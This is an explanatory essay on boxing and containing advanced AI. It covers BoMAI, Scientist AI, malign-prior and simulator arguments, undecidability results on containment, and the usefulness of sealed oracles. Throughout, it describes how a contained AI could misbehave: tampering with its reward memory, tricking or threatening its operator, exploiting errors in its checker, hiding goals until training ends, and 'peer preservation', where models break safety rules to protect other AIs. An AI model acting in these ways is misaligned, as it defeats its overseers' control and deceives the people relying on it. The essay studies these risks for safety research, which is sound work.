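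BoMAI begins without knowing how its environment works. It considers a huge collection of possible world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and what rewards it will get, and it updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. In most episodes it does whatever earns the most reward according to the most probable model. In the others, a human mentor chooses its actions so that it can learn from the results. The probability of such an episode is

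min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a positive constant. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it asks the mentor less and less often.

#### What the theorems need

The results about BoMAI's intelligence assume that the true world-model and how the mentor really acts are both among the possibilities it considers. Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's predictions about its own behaviour and the mentor's become accurate, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The assumption also makes BoMAI far too demanding to run in practice, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

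A subtler problem for the safety result is that the reward the operator types is stored as a number in the computer's memory. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever that memory cell contains, including anything written there later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting some outside process that eventually changed the cell. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits all the evidence as well as the correct one.

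Evidence can't distinguish the two beliefs, so Cohen and colleagues rely on their starting probabilities. They give each world-model a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, for its calculations during an episode, and multiply its starting probability by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Memory between episodes is unlimited. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can do all its calculations about that world afterwards, but one that follows outside events during the episode needs extra cells. If β is 0.01 and the model needs ten extra cells, it starts out 10²⁰ times less probable.

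A world-model is "benign" if, in that model, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions during that episode. The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The proof starts from the fact that BoMAI's preferred model eventually becomes very accurate. If the memory penalty is severe enough, that model will almost certainly eventually use no more memory than the true one. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would use more, so the preferred model must be benign.

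#### What remains uncertain

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for it from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. They call this a proof of concept, and it falls far short of showing that the assumption holds for models of the whole world.

Another weakness is that the theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", with no indication of how long that takes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That seems reasonable for a system that starts out ignorant, but not for one already trained on internet text.

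BoMAI still has reasons to misbehave inside the room. It earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right, and it could seek a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues don't think such threats are very dangerous, because the operator could make them empty by doing nothing after leaving. For simple tasks, they suggest replacing the operator with an automatic reward-giver. If a proof checker did that job for the sealed machine, there would be nobody in the room to threaten, but BoMAI would have an incentive to exploit any error in the checker.

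### Scientist AI, a predictor with one right answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. One part of it generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

Bengio and colleagues' reason for expecting such a system to stay harmless resembles the case for predetermined answers. They want the data and the system's starting assumptions to determine a single correct probability for each question, so that a system with a hidden goal would have no choice of answers. Training adjusts the system's answers toward that probability using a fixed set of data, and never rewards the system for what happens after it answers.

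The argument has an exception, which the paper acknowledges. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If B is impossible, as in "How likely is rain tomorrow if 7 is an even number?", this is 0 divided by 0. The training objective would then favour no answer over another, so a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. The paper recommends rejecting questions that assume something impossible or extremely unlikely. The same problem limits another of its precautions, which is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the system's answer, much as with a counterfactual oracle. That question has a definite answer only if the imagined situation is consistent with what the system knows.

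A bigger gap is that a real system only approximates the correct probability. A checker like the sealed machine's can't test a claim that something is 30% likely. Suppose the correct answer is 0.300 and nobody can detect an error of 0.01 or less. If the system answers to three decimal places, it can choose any of the 21 numbers from 0.290 to 0.310, or about 4.4 bits of freedom per answer.

#### The 2026 follow-up

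*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the stage before the system reaches the correct answers. It notes that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, and proposes instead to "train the AI within the box", so that it probably never develops preferences.

Two features of the training are meant to achieve this. First, the developers label most text as something a person said, so the system learns that a certain author wrote "X" and has to work out separately how likely X is to be true. This should teach it to explain what people say without imitating their aims. Second, the training is "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours one version of the system over another because of what happened when people used its predictions. Developers would break this rule even by picking the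 saved version that made the best forecasts after release.

The main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The paper groups all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some members over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

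The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. A safety filter uses the predictor's own estimates to block any output that seems too likely to cause harm, so a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly. For example, if a harmful plan required 40 independent errors and each had a 50% chance of going the dangerous way, R would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If training multiplied that by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be no more than about one in a billion.

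But the errors might not be independent, since a single hidden goal could produce all 40. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because C would be large if training tended to produce such goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. This is close to Byrnes's hunch, and the formula shows how much the theorem's result depends on it.

The paper sets out requirements for labelling the data but doesn't give a finished method. Its guarantee also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or agents that someone builds on top of one. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and controls on how people use the system.

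### Goals that nobody specified

All these proposals describe what a system should be like or how to train it, but training selects systems by their behaviour. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training can produce a system whose goal led to good scores during training but differs from the one its makers intended. If such a system understood its situation, it might behave well just to get through training.

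Today's models sometimes act on goals that nobody gave them. *AI Safety* mentions "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems, and suggests that this may come from imitating human drives, since the models learn by predicting text that people wrote. If that is right, it is a strong reason not to assume that a language model in the box would have proving theorems as its only goal. It is weaker evidence that a system trained only on formal proofs would have other goals.

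The main reply is that unwanted goals make a theory's description longer, and Scientist AI favours theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability. Bengio and colleagues calculate that ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and they think an elaborate hidden agenda would need many more bits. Such an agenda would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

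Drexler made a related proposal in 2015. Developers would have an advanced AI rewrite another AI to be as small as possible while still able to learn. A specific plan for the outside world has to contain facts about that world. An AI doesn't need those facts to learn, so the rewriting would tend to remove them. Drexler considered the objection that an AI might hide plans inside parts it does need. He answered that the rewriting could replace those parts with simpler ones that did the same job, without anyone having to understand the old ones.

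This argument works better against detailed plans than against goals. A goal such as "get more computing power" is short, and a capable AI could work out the plan later from whatever it had learned by then. Both sides accept that training tends to favour simple solutions, but Byrnes's critic drew the opposite conclusion from this, that a network with an unwanted goal might be the simplest one that does well in training. They disagree about whether the simplest system that can solve very hard problems has goals of its own, and nobody has been able to test this on a superintelligence.

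### Imagined simulators

An AI with no goals of its own might still be influenced by other minds, even imaginary ones. This objection applies mainly to systems that try to work out where their data comes from.

#### The universal prior

The universal prior is an idealised method for predicting any sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program of L bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more.

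In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that this method would be open to manipulation. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those. The beings might realise that someone in another universe could be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their own universe to output exactly the data that this person has seen, followed by false predictions that serve their own aims. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a plain summary of the argument. (The universal prior is also called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff.)

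Christiano later retold this as a story in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Suppose the data comes from a camera on Earth. An honest program has to simulate our universe and specify which camera to read, and picking out one camera in the whole universe takes many bits. The beings in the other universe can make their message much easier to find, for example by writing it in clumps of matter the size of stars, so their program might be shorter than the honest one. The attempt could also take few of their resources, because if they made it with only 1% probability, their program would lose only about 7 bits of weight (log₂ 100 is 6.6).

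The post's author objected that the beings couldn't know how their universe produces its output. In the author's example, 80 unknown instructions with three possibilities each give 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, combinations. Intelligence doesn't help with a pure guess, so their chance of success should be no better than the chance that a random camera is the source. Christiano answered that the beings could ignore the combinations they had no way to influence and try many of the others at once.

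*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more basic problem that no program can compute the universal prior exactly. The beings therefore can't use it themselves or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense, and no real AI can use it either. The argument matters in practice only if it also holds for the approximations that real systems use, and nobody has shown that it does.

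One could also reply that if simulators really are the best explanation of the data, a good reasoner should take them seriously, so their influence isn't an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts earlier support for this view. A commenter on the post explained that an AI can't just decide to ignore such influences, because to the AI they look like ordinary beliefs about the world, and it needs beliefs to decide anything.

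#### The most probable environment

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a version that doesn't need the universal prior. A distant superintelligence runs a million simulations of an AI like ours. If our AI can't tell itself apart from the simulated ones and thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it will put its chance of being the real one at about one in a million. It may then try to please whoever it thinks is running the simulation. The distant superintelligence doesn't have to run the simulations, as long as our AI expects it to.

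According to Arbital, we should expect this if the AI reasons about what causes its observations, believes that distant superintelligences would want to influence it in this way, and has goals that depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. For example, an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want has to form beliefs about who its programmers are.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends building the first advanced AIs so that they never think about aliens, since no known task for a limited AI requires it. Christiano thought it was futile to keep a sophisticated AI from considering something people can imagine so easily, but he was more optimistic about other solutions. He regarded an AI's near-certainty that it was in a simulation as a failure of learning. An AI that had wrongly predicted this a hundred times should learn to stop. The reply on Arbital was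 that this works only if the belief is false. If the distant superintelligence really did run a million simulations, the AI's belief would be correct, so correcting its mistakes wouldn't help.

The danger is much greater for Scientist AI than for the sealed machine. The sealed machine's AI can prove theorems without considering where they came from, and even if it believed in simulators, it couldn't make the checker accept a false proof. At most, the simulators could influence whether it gave a proof and which one. Scientist AI, however, is designed to explain where its data came from. If its starting assumptions gave simulators too much weight, the uniquely correct answer would be the one the simulators wanted, and more training would bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore list a neutral choice of starting assumptions and data among the conditions for their safety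 argument.

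## Does computability theory rule containment out?

Computability theory does not rule out containment. It rules out a general test that can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. The builders of a boxed AI don't need such a test, because they only have to check the program they plan to run, and they can refuse to run anything they can't verify.

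The best-known argument that computability theory rules out containment appears in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). Many popular summaries presented its theorem as a proof that nobody can make a complex AI safe.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, whose input, D, is the state of the world. They divide the containment problem into two parts:

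- The harming problem is to write a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
- The control problem is to write a function that blocks R if Harm reports danger and lets it run otherwise.

Containment in this sense means deciding whether a program may act at all, whereas boxing limits how it can act.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If such a program existed, called Halts, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary would take the code of any program, use Halts to predict whether that program stops when given its own code, and do the opposite. When given its own code, Contrary would run forever if Halts predicted that it would stop, and stop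 if Halts predicted that it would run forever. Halts would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that Harm would solve the halting problem. Take any program T and any input I, and put them into this short program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans stands for some command that definitely harms people. The argument has five steps:

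1. T can't hurt anyone by itself, because it is isolated from the outside world.
2. If T stops, the computer goes on to the next line and people come to harm.
3. If T never stops, the computer never reaches that line and nobody comes to harm.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) therefore returns "yes" exactly when T stops on input I.
5. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

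Nobody has to run HaltHarm for this to work. It is enough to give its code to Harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, and that its programming language has at least one command like HarmHumans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

### One program is easier than all of them

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of the argument to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. Rice showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a particular way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. This applies even to harmless behaviour, such as printing the letter X.

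CSER's main objection is that developers care about particular programs rather than all possible programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

A program doesn't have to stop for people to verify it. Consider this one:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
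    if n is odd: HarmHumans()
    n = n + 2
```

A short proof shows that this program is safe. The number n starts out even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so n is never odd and the program never reaches the harmful command. Testing can't show this, because there is always another step to test.

Replacing "n is odd" with "n is not the sum of two primes" gives a program like the example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). That program is safe exactly when the Goldbach conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, which shows only that there is no early counterexample.

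Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions, so it doesn't settle whether the Goldbach program is safe. Any single program is either safe or not, and somebody may find a proof one way or the other.

The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues give as an example of a hard problem, shows how this can happen. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can, and then stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, the best known machine with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others might still have beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none of them beats it, and checked the proof in Coq. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger machines will keep requiring new methods.

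CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs. Its builders could design it not to. Even a system that can simulate any program may be harmless if the simulated programs can't reach a harmful command. The proof relies on this in its first step, which treats an arbitrary program T as safe because it is isolated. The theorem therefore assumes the kind of isolation that boxing tries to achieve. Real computers give off heat and radio waves, so a real box may fail to provide this isolation, but that is a problem of physics and engineering.

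Alfonseca and colleagues rejected proving programs correct as an approach to superintelligence. They argued that it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and information about the whole world. The sealed machine has no sensors and its operators choose its input, so this objection is mostly about how useful the machine would be.

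### Yampolskiy's use of the theorem

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he includes the proof from the 2016 version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper among his evidence, but notes that it holds "only for arbitrary programs".

Yampolskiy accepts that designers could in theory build a particular AI with safety in mind, but expects that in practice people will have to deal with an arbitrary one. He bases this on attendance at a leading machine learning conference, which may have 10,000 attendees, of whom up to 100 go to a safety workshop. By this estimate, safety-minded researchers would have about a 1% chance of building the first general AI, or about 9% if they were ten times as productive as their colleagues.

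These figures are very rough, and the conclusion uses "arbitrary" in two senses. An AI that somebody built without thinking about safety is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about it. The program might be so large and hard to understand that nobody could find a proof. That would be a serious problem, but computability theory doesn't establish it.

Yampolskiy also writes that deterministic systems are much easier to control and that existing tools can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. This partly supports the idea of a fixed computation, although a superintelligence would be far more complex than a tic-tac-toe program.

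### Refusing whatever the checker can't verify

In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the theorem's authors, said that a containment algorithm is unusable because it might never finish, and people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. But a box can keep a program from running until the algorithm approves it.

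Pérez-Acle analyses such a rule, under which a gatekeeper must judge from a program's code whether it will ever "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every unsafe program by running it in isolation until it opens the safe. But a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program will also never approve some safe ones, however long it runs.

Rejecting some safe programs matters only if people need them. The simplest rule is to approve only programs without the forbidden command. When Pérez-Acle applied this rule to all model machines with three states, it approved 71.9% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. With five states, it approved 47.3% of the safe ones. The Linux operating system uses a more sophisticated rule for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core. It loads only those that its verifier can prove safe.

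Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as people like, though never zero. But if the gatekeeper may refuse any program it can't verify as safe, it can be designed to err only by refusing safe programs, at least if it has no bugs.

Some of the programs the gatekeeper refuses are surprisingly simple. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for valid evidence the gatekeeper would accept as proof that the program is safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the gatekeeper is reliable, no such evidence can exist, so the program searches forever and does no harm. A person who trusts the gatekeeper can conclude that the program is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result for AI checkers. An AI that is accurate and that people trust to verify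 whether programs do harm can't match human reasoning at that task.

Ordinary programs rarely cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and of those the tests could classify, only 1.6% were unsafe. Running the programs for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. These results are less reassuring for a boxed superintelligence, which could write programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

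### Programs that always stop

The halting problem disappears if every program has a time limit. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always stop, for example by ending each run after a fixed number of steps. If the input has L bits, people can in principle run the system on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and judge every output. But a 100-character message has about 800 bits, so there are roughly 10²⁴¹ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

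Melo and colleagues therefore recommend judging each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The sealed machine does something similar, since its checker turns every proof into a 1 or a 0. Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if someone puts the system in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent. The loop may never end, and the judgments cover only single outputs.

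A fixed computation has only one input, so there is only one run to check, but checking it in advance may take as long as the run itself. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that has a time limit of T steps and runs the checker on its own code. If the checker approves, the program opens the safe, and otherwise it does nothing. If the checker finishes well within the limit, its verdict is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on some programs, and might as well run them in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. This favours sandboxing over prediction, provided that the sandbox can recognise and block everything that matters.

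*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) disputes that finite machines solve the problem. The paper accepts that an exhaustive search can verify one fixed, finite system, but shows that no algorithm can verify a property across all finite systems, or decide in general whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. A program with fixed code and inputs avoids both problems, even if it learns as it runs, because the learning is part of the same fixed run.

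But Gumbau Mezquita also points out that checking a single finite system can take far too long. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about three billion billion years. Computer programs can take even longer to check, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states.

An interactive proof could spare the checker most of this work, because whether a program with limited memory ever performs a forbidden operation is a PSPACE question. The AI would have to do the work instead, and in the worst case no physical computer could finish it.

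### Defining harm

Most of these results replace harm with something much simpler, such as a command called HarmHumans or an instruction to open a safe. A real version of Harm would have to predict what people will do with the AI's answer and decide which consequences count as harm. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the function that judges the outputs. Pérez-Acle also notes that a forbidden operation is not a model of harm.

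The builders of the sealed machine can state narrower requirements, for instance that the software sends only a 1 or a 0 to the lamp, and only at a fixed time. They might even prove that the software meets these requirements. But software that met them all could still release a true answer that is dangerous to know.

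## Would the answers be useful enough, and would developers accept the limits?

Checked answers could be very useful in mathematics and some kinds of engineering, but nobody has shown how they would protect people from unboxed AI systems. Developers seem unlikely to accept the limits, because a boxed system can do much less of what customers pay for.

### The objection that a safe oracle is useless

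At the end of Arbital's dialogue, Bob grants that the provability oracle might work and asks how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would save the world. Alice replies that the machine could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob, speaking for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, says that they spend most of their time thinking up theorems, not proving them. He adds that they have almost never needed to know whether a precise statement was true and been unable to settle it within about a week. If they had owned Alice's machine from the start, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his own would be ahead by only a week or a month.

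Bob judges the machine by whether it could carry out a pivotal act, an action large enough to prevent others from later building a dangerous AI. A team that boxes its own superintelligence doesn't stop other teams from building one without a box. Bob's example of a system that could help is a "genie", an AI that acts in the world and builds its own nanotechnology (machines made with molecular precision). It could hold off other superintelligences, at least for a while. A 2022 essay that prompted the post on IP-Oracles gives destroying all the world's GPUs as another example of a pivotal act, and as a mild overestimate of the power needed.

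Bob thinks that a restriction can reduce an AI's usefulness more than it improves its safety. In an invented example, a genie has a 20% chance of being safe, and a safe genie has a 90% chance of ending the danger, so it succeeds 18% of the time. An oracle has a 95% chance of being safe but only a 1% chance of ending the danger if it is safe, so it succeeds less than 1% of the time. The oracle's owners could make it more useful by asking it to write the code for a genie, but they would then have to trust that code, and the result would be only as safe as the genie. Arbital's notes make the more general claim that when people spell out how a restricted AI would save the world, their plan usually turns out to be either unsafe or not very useful.

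The oracle compares better if failures count too. With the same figures, the genie does harm 80% of the time, while the oracle leaves the world as it was about 94% of the time, and its owners can then try something else. So Bob's objection is strongest if another team is about to build a dangerous AI, which would leave no time for a second attempt.

### What people might ask for

The 2022 post's author agrees that usefulness becomes the critical question once the design is safe, and rates several possible uses:

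| Use of an IP-Oracle | Is it possible? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding software flaws, breaking encryption | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
| Designing AI that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

No use on the list is both clearly possible and clearly pivotal, which somewhat supports Bob's view. The author aimed only to show that such a machine would greatly change the strategic situation, and acknowledges that the main obstacle is that people have no mathematical definition of the questions they most want to ask.

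In nanotechnology, for example, people might be able to specify a molecular machine precisely and ask the oracle for a design that meets the specification, because physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws. The author didn't feel qualified to judge how hard it would be to write the specification. If people had to solve most of the design problem to write it, the oracle would save them little work.

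An oracle could help people find an AI they can understand. Today's training methods adjust the numbers in a neural network little by little to reduce its errors, which works only for programs that can change gradually. An oracle could search for the best program of any kind, so people could require one made of simple, separate parts. They might then understand it well enough to trust it with a pivotal act. But they would first have to define mathematically which programs count as understandable.

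The abilities in the first row of the table now exist. In 2026, AI systems outside any box proved famous theorems, wrote verified software, found errors in Lean's kernel and weakened several cryptographic schemes. None of this stopped anyone from building more powerful AI, so "probably not pivotal" looks right so far. The author also expected public knowledge of such abilities to attract more investment in AI, which would make the original problem worse.

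Scientist AI, the predictor that estimates probabilities, would accept a much wider range of questions. Bengio and colleagues propose using it to speed up science, guard against harmful actions by other AI systems, and research how to build superintelligence safely. Guarding against other systems comes closest to what Bob wants, but it works only if their developers install the guard. No checker can confirm Scientist AI's estimates, so it also lacks the provability oracle's main advantage.

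### What a bare "yes" about the Riemann hypothesis is worth

Since November 2026, people have been able to see how useful a "yes" to Alice's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, is. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it states that all of the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value.

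In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657,

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard formula for estimating it. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the estimate there can be wrong by at most 1.1 million. The bound also holds for numbers so large that nobody could ever count the primes below them.

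According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirms them all. A lamp signalling "yes" could also have confirmed them, because none of them depends on how the hypothesis is proved. But this case is unusually favourable, because mathematicians had spent more than a century working out what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Few other statements have had so many of their consequences worked out in advance.

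Yates expects little immediate practical change, and primality testing shows why. In the 1970s Gary Miller found a way to prove that a number n is prime if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to run a quick test with each whole number up to 2(ln n)². For a number with 2,048 binary digits, that is about four million tests. Ordinary software runs perhaps 40, with numbers chosen at random, and has less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of accepting a number that isn't prime. Proving that the number is prime would take about 100,000 times as long, so hardly anyone has a reason to switch.

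The example also shows that what Alice learns depends heavily on the question she chooses. Alpöge's code proves the generalised hypothesis too, but Alice asked only about the original one, so her lamp would not have confirmed Miller's method.

### What mathematicians want besides the "yes"

Like Alice, mathematicians now know the answer without knowing the reason. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The people who checked the proof also treated it much as Alice would have. According to the Lean community blog, they ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected.

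But Alice would have burned the proof, and mathematicians are now trying to understand this one. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, wrote on the day of the release, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to other parts of mathematics. He expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that there was at least a human author who could help. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

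The written version that Alpöge held back is also less hopeless than it first sounded. Alpöge has admitted that the figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. The real length is 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and Alpöge expects most of the proof to be unnecessary.

Mathematicians disagree about how much the bare result is worth. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a blog post by a number theorist, asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. It compares the discovery to finding a library book that everyone can now try to read, and says that work on RH can now begin.

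De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Conrad. They argue that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, a provability oracle could never give anyone a proof, because it is designed to keep people from seeing one. Its operators would still learn something true and important, but they would not get what many mathematicians care about most. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and that they lose this role when a machine can produce them without that understanding.

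A bare answer might even harm a field. In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. A lamp's answer would remove much of the motivation to keep trying without supplying any ideas, although knowing that a proof exists may make it easier to look for one.

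The Riemann case also differs from the sealed machine because nobody boxed the AI, and Alpöge worked on the problem with it. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the human contribution mattered more earlier on. Persiflage couldn't tell how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill with AI systems and how much from access to better models and more computing power. In Alice's design the AI gets no help once the operators close the door, so the proof doesn't show that a boxed system of the same ability would have succeeded.

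The case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a silent AI is stuck or holding back. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that AI still couldn't tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. If a sealed machine had been working on the hypothesis that October and its lamp had stayed dark, even the best-informed operators would probably have thought the AI was really stuck.

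Alice's claim about mathematics therefore looks much stronger than it did when Arbital published the dialogue. But Bob's objection still stands, because proving a result about the zeros of the zeta function would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

### The cost of knowing nothing about people

A less extreme proposal would let people read the answers but keep the AI from learning about human beings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls it STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model, to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything outside those subjects. The hope is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people.

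The forum post that used Dalrymple's recipe to argue for boxing in general cites STEM AI as a good use for a deterministic sandbox. Its author claimed that the sandbox would reduce performance little or not at all, so even selfish companies would use one.

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that this left out the most obvious penalty. He imagined one team whose AI understands people, language, technology and the economy, and another whose AI knows nothing about any of them. The second team's AI may run just as fast, but it can't do many of the tasks that the first team's can.

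Hubinger distinguishes "training competitiveness", which is how efficiently developers can train a system, from "performance competitiveness", which is what the finished system can do. The boxing post's argument about the overhead of running a system in a sandbox is closer to the first, while Byrnes was asking about the second.

Byrnes then set out three opinions about Team B's AI:

- It is so useless that people can ignore it.
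- It can do important things in the world, including pivotal acts.
- It isn't directly useful, but researchers can safely test ideas for aligning AI on it.

He mostly held the first view, had some sympathy for the third, and was very sceptical of the second. Like Bob, he didn't know of any proposed solution to the alignment problem that still needed a proof of a mathematical conjecture.

The boxing post's author replied that technology was a reasonably safe subject and that the AI might even be allowed to know about the human economy. Byrnes pointed out that this contradicted Dalrymple's condition that the inputs be just as likely in a universe with octopus minds and different physics. An underwater civilisation would have a different clothing industry, and a universe with different atoms would have a different chemical industry.

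He also asked what it would take to design a faster computer chip. The AI would need detailed knowledge of today's chip factories, the tools that engineers can buy and the way compilers work, and an English description of what the chip should do. Ideally, it would also discuss the trade-offs with people. Byrnes expected a really capable AI to design the new factory as well, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Only a few narrow parts of this work, such as some optimisation problems, would be the same in the octopus universe. The post's author conceded that this "might be a big concern" but said it was still worth testing how much a boxed AI could do.

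Byrnes had the stronger argument, at least about the strict version of Dalrymple's condition. How much the condition limits an AI's usefulness depends heavily on the task, though. Another commenter pointed out that an AI needs no facts about the world to do theoretical mathematics, but needs a lot of physics, chemistry and biology to cure cancer, and an understanding of human society to win a war or an election. The post's author replied that medical knowledge is much safer to share than knowledge of politics. Medical knowledge may be less useful to an AI for manipulating people, but it could also help the AI design a disease.

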